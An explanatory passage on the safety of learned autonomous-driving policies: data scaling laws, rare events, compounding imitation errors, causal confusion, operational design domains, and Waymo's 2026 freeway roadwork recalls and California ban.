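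Real datasets contain very uneven shares of different driving situations. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used 8,192 hours of driving that NVIDIA had recorded in more than ten countries. Lane keeping made up 91.8% of it, turns 5.2% and lane changes 3%. About 84% was in daylight and 5% on snow or ice. The smaller of the paper's two models, trained on all of this data, predicted the car's position three seconds ahead with an average error of 0.91 m. The error was 0.88 m for lane keeping but 1.73 m for turns, so the overall figure mostly reflects lane keeping.

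### Rare situations

*Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) argues that the difficulty goes beyond the small share of training examples that show a danger. Training changes the weights in many small steps, each in a direction estimated from a batch of examples. The robotaxi company Waymo used batches of 512 examples for the models in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025). If one example in a million shows a particular danger, only about one such batch in 1,950 contains it. The ordinary examples in the other batches add noise to the estimates.

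Liu and Feng prove a theorem about this noise. It assumes that ordinary examples contribute nothing to the direction on average, and that the size of an example's contribution does not depend on whether the example is rare. If *p* is the share of rare examples, an estimate from all the data then has at least 1/*p* times the variance of an estimate that counts only the rare examples. If one example in a million is rare, the variance is at least a million times as large. Both assumptions hold only roughly in practice, and the second holds mainly at the start of training, when the weights are still close to random, so the factor is best read as an order of magnitude.

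In safety-critical perception tasks, common classes often outnumber rare ones by more than a million to one, but the usual methods of rebalancing a dataset can only handle ratios of up to about a thousand to one. Learning also becomes harder as vehicles become safer, because they produce fewer dangerous events to learn from.

### What more data achieves

In many areas of machine learning, error falls as a power of the number of examples *n*. If it falls as *n*^−0.3, halving the error takes ten times as much data, and halving it again takes another tenfold increase. Developers want to know the exponent for driving because recording and labelling driving data is expensive.

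In *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained planners on between 10,000 and 4 million demonstrations. The largest set was about 30,000 hours long. The error on recorded test drives fell as *n*^−0.188, where *n* is the number of demonstrations. At that rate, halving the error takes about forty times the data, so halving the error reached with the largest set would take about 160 million demonstrations.

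Naumann and colleagues found a steeper fall, but towards a floor. Their fitted curve for the error three seconds ahead, scaled so that training on 16 hours gives about 1, is

error = 0.543 + 1.358 × *h*^−0.396

where *h* is the number of hours. At 8,192 hours the curve gives 0.581, which is only 0.038 above the floor, so unlimited further data of the same kind would improve this model by about 7% at most. They estimate that an improvement of 1% would take 4,000 more hours, 3% would take 29,000 and 5% would take 273,000. These estimates are probably too low. When they fitted the curve only to datasets of up to 2,048 hours, it predicted that 4,793 hours would give a result that actually took 8,192.

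The error floor depends partly on the model. A model with 31.5 million adjustable values needed only about 3,000 hours of data to match the final error of one with 18.4 million. Baniodeh and colleagues therefore increased model size, data and computation together. They trained 84 models, with between 900,000 and 118 million adjustable values, on data from 447,000 hours of human driving. With ten times the computation, the best approach was to make the model about 4.3 times as large and use about 2.8 times as many examples. Loss again fell as a power law towards a constant. For the same amount of computation, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that driving needs relatively more examples because some kinds of driving are uncommon.

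All of these figures come from open-loop tests, which compare a policy's output with a fixed recording. Results are less consistent in closed-loop tests, where the policy's actions change what it sees next. Naumann and colleagues tested their models on two simulated highway routes with little traffic and measured how far the car drove before leaving the drivable area. This distance increased with training data up to 256 hours and then stayed at about 1 km, although the open-loop error kept falling up to 8,192 hours. In Zheng and colleagues' simulations, navigation and efficiency scores rose steadily with more data, but gains in safety and comfort slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations.

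Waymo's models did keep improving in closed-loop simulation, and the number of failed scenarios fell as a power law in training compute, again towards a constant. Baniodeh and colleagues attribute the difference from earlier work to their controlled comparison, which varied only the scale of one simple architecture. Their models also took lists of objects and road features as input instead of camera images, so they did not have to handle simulated images. But a scenario counted as failed if the policy collided or made much more or much less progress than the human driver, so failures could have fallen mainly because the policy's pace became more human. The results are good evidence that larger models trained on more data drive better, but they do not establish how fast collisions decline with scale.

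Choosing the data can help more than increasing the amount. Zheng and colleagues picked two rare scenario types that their planner handled badly and added examples of them, while keeping the dataset at 2 million examples. Increasing the examples of one type of lane change from 4,972 to 21,836 cut the error for that type by 32.9%. According to their overall curve, an equal cut in the average error would take about eight times as much data. For joining a highway from a side road, 842 additional examples cut the error by 16.9%. The method works for any situation that a team has recognised as a weakness and can find in its recordings, but it does not reduce the unknown part of the long tail.

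### Errors that lead to more errors

Human drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so recordings of ordinary driving contain few views from half a metre to the side. If the policy drifts there, its camera image is unlike the training data, which makes another error more likely, and the car drifts further. More recordings of ordinary driving do not fix this problem, and Naumann and colleagues attribute part of the plateau in their closed-loop results to it.

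Suppose a policy makes *T* decisions and takes a wrong action with probability *ε* in the situations that the human driver gets into. Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the policy's expected number of mistakes exceeds the human driver's by at most *T*²*ε*. If one mistake did not make later ones more likely, the bound would be *Tε*. One minute of driving at ten decisions a second gives *T* = 600. With *ε* = 0.0001, the first bound is 36 mistakes and the second is 0.06.

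*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the factor of *T*² with a simple model. The first error occurs at decision *t* with probability *ε*(1 − *ε*)^(*t*−1). If the policy gets every decision wrong from then on, it makes *T* − *t* + 1 mistakes. Weighting these counts by their probabilities and adding them up over the minute gives 17.7 expected mistakes. The chance of any error during the minute is only 5.8%, but a minute with an error contains about 300 wrong decisions on average. *T*²*ε* is a simpler upper limit, about twice as high here.

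The bound is much lower for a policy that can recover from its mistakes. According to *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010), it becomes *uTε* if a wrong action adds at most *u* to the total loss before driving returns to normal. With *u* = 10, the bound in the example is 0.6. But *ε* must now be the error rate in the situations the policy itself gets into, which recordings of good drivers do not cover.

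Ross and colleagues developed a training method called DAgger (dataset aggregation) to supply the missing examples. The policy drives, and an expert gives the right action for each situation it reaches. The team adds these examples to the dataset, retrains the policy and repeats. Ross and colleagues tested the method on a racing game in which a badly steered kart can fall off the track. The policy set the steering five times a second from an image of 25 by 19 pixels. When they trained it only on laps that a person had driven, adding more laps did not improve it, because the laps were all very similar and contained no recoveries. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each adding one lap (about 1,000 examples), the kart never fell off.

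In a second game, the recorded expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. The cloned controller often got stuck directly in front of one, and its training data contained no examples of jumping from there.

It is hard to let a half-trained policy make mistakes on public roads while an expert labels them. Developers can instead create artificial examples of recovering from mistakes. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites ChauffeurNet, whose developers added synthetic disturbances to the training data and extra terms to the objective.

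Researchers disagree about when errors compound. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that the gap between a cloned policy's performance and the expert's can grow in proportion to the task length, *T*, rather than to its square. The analysis trains the policy with the logarithmic loss, which penalises it more heavily the less probable it rated the expert's action. It also assumes that the expert always responds to a situation in the same way, that one set of weights makes every decision, and that some choice of weights reproduces the expert exactly. Without further assumptions, a method that keeps consulting the expert, as DAgger does, cannot improve on this linear growth. In the paper's experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the normalised gap did not increase with task length.

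*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a much worse result for actions such as steering angles, which can take any value in a range. Even when the system damps out disturbances and the expert acts smoothly and predictably, an imitator that is also smooth and deterministic can have an error in use that is exponentially larger than its error on the expert's data. To illustrate exponential growth, suppose a car is 1 cm off its path and the deviation grows by 1% with each decision. After 600 decisions, the car is 3.9 m off.

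The two results are compatible because their assumptions differ. A policy that chooses among a few buttons can match the expert exactly almost every time, but a policy that outputs a steering angle is always slightly off, and it is doubtful that any set of weights reproduces a human driver exactly. Simchowitz and colleagues also list exceptions to their result, including policies that commit to several actions at once, policies whose randomness depends strongly on the situation, and demonstrations that are spread widely enough. Some driving systems use such designs. Waymo's models, for example, choose each movement from a finite list, which Baniodeh and colleagues suspect reduces the compounding of errors. Developers therefore can't tell from theory alone how a given driving policy will behave after a small error, and have to find out in closed-loop tests.

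### The right action for the wrong reason

A policy can match human drivers in every recording and still respond to the wrong cue. Suppose the camera can see a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly in the recordings, so training may give it a large weight and a pedestrian in the road a small one. When the policy drives, the light comes on only after the policy has braked, so it stays off and the car does not brake for the pedestrian. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine named this problem in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). More recordings of the same kind do not reveal it, because the light accompanies braking in all of them.

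The car's recent motion is a more common example of such a cue, since a car that has been standing still usually stays still the next moment. Naumann and colleagues left past positions out of their model's input for this reason, but kept the current speed and acceleration. Zheng and colleagues give causal confusion as one reason their planner's obedience to traffic rules improved only unsteadily with more data.

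Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, tested directly whether policies depend on irrelevant cues. They trained one policy by imitation, on up to about 80,000 recorded traffic scenes, and another by reinforcement learning (trial and error in a simulator), on up to about 10,000. Then they removed some or all of the other vehicles from 10,000 scenes that the policies had not trained on. With all other vehicles removed, both policies drove off the road more often and made less progress towards their goals, even though an empty road should be easier to drive on. The recordings mostly show busy traffic, and the policies had apparently learned to use other cars as a guide to where the road goes. The effect was smaller in policies trained on more scenes but did not disappear.

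The same study also used a probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal values, to estimate where the network predicted other vehicles would be in the near future. Before collisions, the signal for the other car was weak and diffuse until the last second (ten time steps). The shuttle in the earlier example could not stop from 40 km/h in the distance it covers in one second, so a warning that late would not prevent the crash. The probe is coarse, dividing the surroundings into 12.5 m squares, and may be too simple to extract all the information a network holds. The policy trained by reinforcement learning had too few collisions for a detailed analysis, though its pattern looked similar.

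Jeon and colleagues then altered the internal values that represent another car's future position, in some cases to correct a wrong prediction. This changed the planned path in 36 of 59 cases for the imitation policy and 37 of 58 for the other policy. Predictions therefore influence plans, but in more than a third of cases the plan did not change.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

If two explanations fit the recordings equally well, the random seed may determine which one the network learns. For example, a very small policy might have two inputs, *x* and *y*, each either 0 or 1. *x* is 1 when a pedestrian is in the road, and *y* is 1 when a car in the next lane is braking. The policy brakes with strength *w*₁*x* + *w*₂*y*, where 1 is full braking. In every recording, either both things happen and the driver brakes fully, or neither happens and the driver does not brake.

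Any two weights that add up to 1 fit these recordings perfectly. Because *x* and *y* are always equal, each training step changes both weights by the same amount, so training never changes the difference between them, which the seed set.

| | Seed A | Seed B |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights (*w*₁, *w*₂) | 0.2, 0.0 | −0.5, 0.3 |
| Weights after training | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.9 |
| Error on any test drawn like the recordings | 0 | 0 |
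| Braking for a pedestrian when no other car is braking | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Both policies have a perfect test score, but one brakes six times as hard as the other for a pedestrian on an otherwise empty road, and neither brakes fully. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues called this kind of difference between models that test equally well underspecification. They found it in large networks that differed only in their random seeds. The networks scored about equally on ordinary tests but diverged on stress tests. Codevilla and colleagues reported in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) that the success of a cloned driving policy could vary considerably with the seed.

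Research papers often report one policy per setting, which hides this variation. Jeon and colleagues trained with three seeds for each amount of data and probed the best of the three, which is sensible for studying what a good policy has learned. But a safety case has to cover the particular weights installed in the vehicle, and evidence from a model trained with another seed supports it only to the extent that the two models behave alike.

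The average loss also does not fully determine driving style. Baniodeh and colleagues expected their policies to differ in assertiveness, so they adjusted a separate setting for each one until all were about equally assertive before comparing failures. Without that adjustment, a model could have seemed worse only because it was more assertive. Developers can find situations where the data do not determine the behaviour by training several policies with different seeds and checking where their outputs diverge. Agreement between the policies is weaker evidence, because they may all have learned the same wrong cue.

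### Learning by driving in a simulator

In reinforcement learning, the policy drives in a simulator and receives rewards for things like progress and penalties for things like collisions or leaving the road. Training maximises the expected total. In the formula at the start, simulated experience replaces recorded data, and the reward replaces similarity to a human driver.

Reinforcement learning in simulation removes some of the problems of behaviour cloning. The policy experiences the results of its own errors, so it can learn to recover from them. The reward can penalise a collision directly, whereas behaviour cloning penalises only differences from the recorded driving. Developers can also make rare encounters common in training. But the policy's behaviour now depends on how they weight the rewards and how the simulated road users act, and the policy still cannot learn from situations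 that the simulator cannot produce.

Rowe and colleagues trained an end-to-end policy this way without using human paths as targets. First, a small "teacher" policy, given exact positions instead of images, learned by driving among copies of itself, some cautious and some aggressive. A larger "student" policy then learned from the teacher with a version of DAgger. The student drove in a simple world where vehicles and pedestrians are boxes, traffic lights are small spheres and lane markings are flat strips. Finally, they adapted only the student's perception network to real camera images. The table compares the student's driving scores (higher is better) with those of a policy that has the same architecture but learned from human driving. Both drove in HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator in which neither had trained.

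| HUGSIM scenes | Trained on human driving | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73.3 | 67.4 |
| Medium | 34.6 | 51.9 |
| Hard | 18.8 | 19.1 |
| Extreme | 32.5 | 21.6 |
| Average over all scenes | 35.7 | 38.5 |

Self-play has the better average because of its results in the medium scenes, but in the extreme scenes it does much worse than the policy that learned from people. Average route completion is even closer, at 50.1% for self-play and 49.8% for the policy that learned from people, but in the extreme scenes the figures are 35.4% and 47.1%. Quoting only the averages in a safety case would make the two policies look nearly interchangeable.

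The reinforcement learning policy that Jeon and colleagues trained had far fewer collisions than the imitation policy and covered 99% of the distance to its goals. But like the imitation policy, it drove worse on an empty road than among other cars, so practice in a simulator had not removed its dependence on them. Guan and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that reinforcement learning is most useful when added to imitation, to help a policy interact with other road users and recover from errors.

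### Situations that are missing from the driving data

A policy may handle a situation well even if that situation was missing from the training data and so had no weight in the objective. Zheng and colleagues removed two of their 23 scenario types from the training data, steering around an obstacle on a highway and waiting to turn. With 50,000 demonstrations of the other types, the planner's error was clearly larger on the missing types than on similar scenarios it had trained on. With 2 million demonstrations, the gap almost disappeared, and the planner did better on the highway obstacles than on some scenarios it had trained on. The data contained fast driving and low-speed avoidance separately, and the network had combined them. This is evidence of generalisation, but the test was open-loop and the unseen situations were made up of familiar parts.

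Other rare events have no such familiar parts. *Foundation models For autonomous driving*, a 2025 Waymo presentation by Vanhoucke, lists a barbecue grill falling off a truck, falling skateboarders and toddlers on the loose. Developers hope to handle such cases with vision-language models, which they train on huge collections of images and text before adapting them to driving. One slide shows a car lying on its roof across streetcar tracks. The model described the accident and the emergency workers, and advised slowing down significantly, being prepared to stop and not hindering the response. A model trained only on driving would need recordings of overturned cars to respond this way, but the vision-language model could draw on general knowledge of what an overturned car means.

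Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* reports that the company was using such models in its vehicles by August 2026. The models supply hints about what is happening in a scene, such as what a police officer's hand signals at a crash mean, and help in situations "far outside its standard training data". Waymo found them too slow for real-time control and too weak in spatial awareness to drive without other components, so faster networks handle the immediate driving. This is Waymo's own account, and it gives no figures for how often the hints are right or how often they change what the vehicle does.

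*OpenLongTail* (2026) tested vision-language-action policies, which output a path as well as text, on 53 rare events in closed-loop simulation. Pretraining was not enough, and the policies initially scored low and collided often. Additional training on synthetic camera views of rare events raised the average score from 0.534 to 0.748 and eliminated the collisions. Training on real recordings from several cameras gave almost the same score, 0.764. Even if the 53 events were a random sample of all rare events, the absence of collisions would be consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 5.5%.

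A driving model that uses language can also describe a scene correctly and still choose the wrong manoeuvre. Guan and colleagues criticise surveys of the field for paying too little attention to whether language improves closed-loop planning or only the model's answers to questions. Liu and Feng consider these models promising for rare events because people learn to drive in under a hundred hours by drawing on other knowledge, but they warn that the models also invent things that are not there.

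Pretraining makes it harder to describe what a policy was trained on. A team can count the wheelchair users in its own recordings, as the newer standards call for, but it usually can't count them in the web-scale data used to pretrain a vision-language model. When a policy built on such a model handles an overturned car well, the team may not know whether the policy generalised or had been trained on many similar pictures. This matters for the safety case because generalisation might extend to the next strange object on the road, whereas familiarity with overturned cars would not.

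## What an operational design domain can and cannot limit

Developers can choose where and when a learned policy drives, even if they cannot predict how it will respond to an unfamiliar object. The operational design domain (ODD) specifies these conditions, and every claim in the safety case depends on them. For example, the claim might be that a shuttle stops for pedestrians on a particular loop, in daylight, without ice. The ODD describes conditions in human categories, but the policy's behaviour depends on how densely its training data covered each combination of circumstances, in categories the policy formed itself. These may not match the categories in the ODD.

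### Writing an ODD

The usual vocabulary for describing an ODD comes from BSI PAS 1883, a British specification from 2020, and ISO 34503, an international standard from 2023. Both sort conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. Scenery covers zones, the type and shape of the road, junctions, structures such as tunnels, and temporary changes such as roadworks. Environmental conditions cover weather, smoke and dust, light, and radio connections. Dynamic elements are the other traffic and the vehicle's own speed. For each attribute, the ODD's author states which values are included or excluded, with numbers if possible, because two engineers may disagree on whether rain is light but can agree on whether more than 5 mm is falling per hour.

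A shortened ODD for the invented shuttle might look like this.

| Group | Attribute | Inside the ODD | Outside the ODD | How the shuttle can tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Zone | The 6 km loop between station and hospital | All other roads | Position on a stored map |
| Scenery | Junctions | Traffic lights, give-way signs | Roundabouts, level crossings | Stored map |
| Scenery | Temporary changes | Work vehicles parked at the kerb | Closed lanes, detours | Cameras, notices from the city |
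| Environment | Weather | Rain up to 5 mm an hour | Heavier rain, snow, ice | Rain sensor, thermometer, cameras |
| Environment | Light | Sunrise to sunset | Night | Clock |
| Dynamic elements | Traffic | Cars, buses, cyclists, pedestrians | Processions, police directing traffic | Cameras |
| Dynamic elements | Own speed | Up to 40 km/h | Above 40 km/h | Wheel sensors |

Sub-claim C, that the shuttle carries no passengers outside the stated context, depends on the last column, which is not part of the taxonomy. A clock can establish that the sun has set, but only the learned perception system can detect a lane closure that nobody reported in advance.

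A real ODD can be much broader. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), sent to California's utilities regulator, contains the ODD that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved in November 2025. It includes freeways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots and driveways, at all speed limits and all hours. It includes all rain and fog, and excludes only "widespread snow or ice accumulation on the roadway", without giving a number for "widespread". Maps mark the area it covers. It has no entry for roadworks or closed lanes, so a closed freeway lane is inside the ODD. Waymo adds that it may restrict its vehicles further at certain times, around certain road features or in certain weather. On a given day, the fleet may therefore operate in a much narrower set of conditions than the approved ODD allows, and a safety case has to specify which of the two it covers.

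### Ten attributes, 9.8 million combinations

An ODD with ten attributes and five values for each has 5^10 = 9,765,625 combinations. Some of these cannot occur, such as heavy snow at 30 °C, but a real ODD has more than ten attributes. The 8,192 hours of driving that Naumann and colleagues used for training would provide about three seconds for each combination. Even the 447,000 hours used in Waymo's scaling study would provide less than three minutes for each.

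Real driving data covers conditions unevenly. In Naumann and colleagues' data, 3% of the driving was lane changes, 5% was on snow or ice and about 16% was outside daylight. If these were independent, lane changes on snow or ice outside daylight would make up 0.024% of the data, or about two hours. Those two hours would have to represent such lane changes on every type of road, in every traffic density and in every place the vehicle might make them. A team could include snow in its ODD because it has 400 hours of driving on snow or ice, yet have almost no data on some of the manoeuvres this permits.

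Simulation makes full coverage of the combinations feasible. One minute of driving in each would take one simulator 18.6 years, but a thousand could finish in a week. However, each test contains only one course of events. On a dry two-lane street in daylight with moderate traffic, a child may run after a ball, a ladder may fall off a van, or nothing may happen. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 in every combination, the team would need about 3,000 tests without a failure in each, or 29 billion altogether. Even then, the result would hold on real roads only if events occurred there as often as they do in the simulator.

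ODD attributes cover the types and number of road users present, but not what they do. In the UN talks, WMG, an engineering department at the University of Warwick, proposed a change to the draft guidance on safety cases because an ODD contains no definition of traffic behaviour (*ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026). In a recent collision, a Waymo vehicle was following a police officer's directions at an intersection when something temporarily obstructed the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). An ODD could include "police directing traffic", and a test report could show full coverage of that value, even if the officer never disappeared from view in any test.

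A further mismatch arises because the policy's own categories differ from the ODD's. Jeon and colleagues' policies drove worse on an empty road than among other cars. Under the traffic attribute, an empty road would normally count as the easiest value, and few people writing an ODD would think of excluding it. Engineers cannot read the policy's categories from its weights, so they cannot write the ODD in those terms. Even if they could, a regulator or a dispatcher watching the weather forecast could not apply such an ODD.

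### What an ODD does well

The expected rate of harmful events over the whole ODD is

*R* = *p*₁*r*₁ + *p*₂*r*₂ + *p*₃*r*₃ + …

where each *p* is the share of driving that takes place under one combination of conditions, and *r* is the rate of harmful events there. An exclusion sets some of the shares to zero and raises the others in proportion. It does not change any *r*.

Suppose a vehicle has 10 harmful events per million kilometres on ice and 0.5 elsewhere, and 2% of its driving is on ice. Its overall rate is 0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.69. Excluding ice from the operational design domain lowers the rate to 0.5, a reduction of 28%. This doesn't change the policy, so it cannot make the policy worse at something else, as retraining on additional data might.

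An exclusion also reduces what the team has to investigate. Engineers can visit every junction on the shuttle's loop and test it in the rain, at rush hour and with low sun, which they couldn't do if the domain were defined as "urban roads".

ODD attributes also make test results comparable. Suppose a pedestrian detector misses 1% of pedestrians at night and 0.1% by day. A test set with equal numbers of both gives a miss rate of 0.55%. For a fleet that meets 16% of its pedestrians at night, the expected rate is 0.244%, and for the shuttle, which drives only by day, it is 0.1%. All three figures are correct for the same detector, but converting one into another requires the day and night labels. Comparisons with human drivers also depend on ODD attributes. Waymo states in the advice letter that its published crash comparison uses human benchmarks for surface streets. That comparison is therefore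 not evidence about freeways, even though the ODD in the same letter includes them.

### Where the boundary fails

The calculation for ice assumed that the vehicle always recognises ice, but an exclusion that depends on the vehicle's own perception is less effective where that perception is poor. If the vehicle recognises and avoids 90% of icy stretches, and the other 10% are no more dangerous than the ones it avoids, the overall rate falls to 0.52, almost as low as with perfect detection. But ice that is harder to see is probably more dangerous. If the rate on the undetected stretches is 60 instead of 10, the overall rate is 0.62, a reduction of only 10%, compared with 28% under perfect detection.

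Operators often use a proxy that is easier to measure than the hazard itself. In May 2026 Waymo recalled vehicles because, on higher-speed roads, they might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that they possibly could not cross, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy, and all affected vehicles had these changes by 20 April, according to NHTSA. A weather limit can rely on forecasts and rain measurements, so the vehicle does not need to judge the depth of water on the road. But it also keeps vehicles off many passable roads, and it does not prevent them from encountering flooding from a burst water main on a dry day.

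Some events are missing from the ODD because nobody thought of them. Developers can add skateboards to the list after one rolls into the road, but the long tail consists of rare events that are not yet on it. A general exclusion such as "no unusual events" seems to cover these, but it gives the vehicle nothing definite to check. Developers can add a runtime check that detects unfamiliar input, but it has its own error rates.

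The operating distribution can change while the wording of the ODD stays the same. For example, a city may permit electric scooters, or a new school may open beside the shuttle's route. Waymo's ODD already included freeways, and its description, apart from the geographic area, had not changed since March 2025. Waymo began offering freeway trips to the public in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). This changed the conditions the fleet met every day, but no entry for road type or speed had to change. A safety case therefore needs a record of the conditions the fleet actually meets and how often it meets them, as well as the list of conditions in which it may operate.

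### Specifying training data against an ODD

Developers can use the ODD to decide what data to collect. AMLAS, the assurance process from the University of York, calls for requirements on the relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance of the data. For the shuttle, relevance might rule out recordings from countries that drive on the other side of the road. Completeness would mean that every value the ODD includes appears in the data, and accuracy would mean that the labels are right. Balance concerns the number of examples of each situation.

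How hard it is to achieve completeness depends on what the team counts. The ten attributes with five values each have 50 single values, 1,125 pairs of values from different attributes, and 15,000 triples. Testers of ordinary software often aim to cover all pairs, because many known faults appear only when two particular settings coincide, and few require five or six. Each scene has one value for each attribute and so covers 45 pairs, which means a few dozen well-chosen scenes can cover all 1,125. A dataset of only those scenes would teach a network almost nothing, but the team could accurately report that it had 100% pairwise coverage.

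Requirements for a learned component therefore have to specify the amount and variety of training data. For pedestrians who step out from behind parked vehicles, the shuttle's team might require 2,000 recordings from at least 200 places, with at least 300 in rain and 100 that show wheelchair users. The minimum number of places matters because a camera can record hundreds of nearly identical images in half a minute. Such a requirement gives an assessor something to audit and connects the hazard analysis to the data, as the newer standards call for. It cannot establish that the amounts are sufficient, because no formula gives the number of recordings a network needs to learn to stop. The team has to choose a number, train and test the network, and then revise the number.

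Engineers can also look for gaps in the training data by recording the network's internal values for every training and test scene, then searching for test scenes whose values are far from those of every training scene. This can reveal gaps that no ODD attribute describes, but the distance does not measure danger. If the network has learned to ignore wheelchairs, a scene with a wheelchair user may produce nearly the same values as one with an empty pavement.

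### New towns and new weather

The most direct way to test whether an ODD's categories matter to a policy is to change one and leave the others alone. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues did this in *CARLA* (2017), which introduced a widely used driving simulator. They developed an imitation policy and a modular system with learned perception and a hand-written planner, using one virtual town and four weather settings. They then tested each system under two new weather settings, in a second town, and with both changes at once. The table gives the percentage of trips on empty streets in which the vehicle reached its destination in time.

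| | Original town and weather | New weather | New town | New town and new weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy | 86 | 84 | 40 | 44 |
| Modular system | 80 | 94 | 24 | 47 |

Both towns were small and had two-lane streets and simple junctions, so an ODD written in the usual terms would describe them almost identically. Yet the imitation policy's success rate fell by more than half in the new town. New weather, which an ODD would list as a change, made hardly any difference. This is probably because the training data included several weather settings but only one town. Success meant reaching the destination in time, and a collision did not end a trip, so the success rate does not measure safety. The modular system improved in new weather, which suggests that some settings were easier than others.

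The policies of 2026 learn from far more places, so we can infer little about them from the size of these drops. More recent evidence is mixed. The traffic-sign network in the 2026 verification competition did much worse on Chinese signs than on German ones. With enough data, Zheng and colleagues' planner handled scenario types missing from its training data almost as well as familiar ones, although only in an open-loop test. Waymo describes its technology as "highly transferable to new environments", without giving figures, but it also completes a validation process in each new area before it drives there without a human driver. It is right to validate first, because similar entries in two ODDs are weak evidence that a policy will drive equally well in both places.

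### Carrying evidence over to a larger ODD

A manufacturer that had to repeat every test for each new district could hardly expand, so regulators need a rule for when old evidence still counts. The UN working group on automated driving is preparing guidance to accompany the rules of June 2026. The 15 May draft, UNECE's *ADS* (2026), covers how to define an operational design domain and structure a safety case, among other topics, and adds no new obligations.

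WMG proposed amending the paragraph that contained the condition "no new behaviours or traffic flows". It wanted to replace "traffic flows" with traffic flow density and types of dynamic element, both of which are ODD attributes, and to add traffic behaviour to the text on traffic laws. If used as a test for extending an ODD, the revised condition would let a manufacturer reuse evidence when the larger ODD required no new behaviours from the vehicle, had no denser traffic and contained no new types of road user.

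This rule would correctly stop a manufacturer from treating freeways as a minor extension of city streets, since merging at 100 km/h is a new behaviour. It would also be easy to apply, because an assessor would only need to compare two lists. An assessor can learn a lot from this comparison for an analytic component, because the proof about following distance still holds in the new district if its assumptions about speed and braking do. But a learned policy can fail for reasons that appear in neither list. The policy failed in the second CARLA town even though the town would have met the revised condition, with no new behaviours, density or road users.

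The condition is therefore better for rejecting a reuse of evidence than for approving one. A manufacturer that meets it still needs a large enough sample of driving from the new area to show that the policy performs about as well there. This matters in cases like Waymo's expansion to San Diego and Sacramento, which the DMV approved in November 2025. Both were new areas under an otherwise unchanged ODD. The same approval applied that ODD to a new vehicle, the Ojai, a change that an ODD does not record.

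### Closed freeway lanes in 2026

*Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways* describes how Waymo prepared for freeway driving partly with synthetic scenarios that varied its own vehicle's behaviour, the actions of others and the environment. Roadworks nevertheless became the main problem. One vehicle drove past signs for closed ramps into planned roadworks in Phoenix on 11 April 2026, and five more did so on 19 April. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo reported these incidents in its filing for a June recall of 3,871 vehicles (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026).

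The filing gives two possible causes: the system failed to recognise the roadworks, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. If it failed to recognise the roadworks, an ODD entry excluding them would not have helped, because the vehicle would not have detected that it was leaving its ODD. A vehicle that overlooks one closure in fifty will drive into that one whether or not the ODD excludes closed lanes. The entry affects only the other forty-nine, where the vehicle already has the information it needs to stay out.

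A "no freeways" limit is different because it does not depend on the policy recognising anything. Freeways are on the map and their locations are stable, so the operator can remove them from every vehicle's routes. Waymo restricted freeway driving on 19 May, one day after the incidents in the Bay Area. When it submitted NHTSA's form on 17 June, it could still describe the software remedy only in general terms. According to the amended filing of 2 July, the update began on 16 June, four weeks after the restriction, and reached all driverless vehicles by 29 June. Freeway driving resumed from 25 June, and public trips from 29 July, initially in Phoenix.

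Waymo's update was meant to improve recognition of roadworks, give them higher priority and slow the vehicle when it detected that it might be in a work zone. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned roadworks in advance and enabled more remote assistance. Advance information about closures helps because the vehicle can get part of what it needs from a database instead of perception, but this works only if the road authority reports every closure and the crew keeps to the schedule.

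The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents involving closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three vehicles entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a vehicle tried to get past California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Highway 280, which no database of planned roadworks would have listed. The DMV found an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred Waymo's driverless vehicles from all California freeways, effective 11 November (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the department notes that the new incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed the incidents of 18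 May.

Waymo then stopped all freeway driving. It had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). On 19 November it filed a further recall for closed lanes. According to Rivers, the recall documents list 4,488 vehicles across the fifth and sixth generations of its driving system. Claims Journal noted that the company was still working on a remedy and had reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events.

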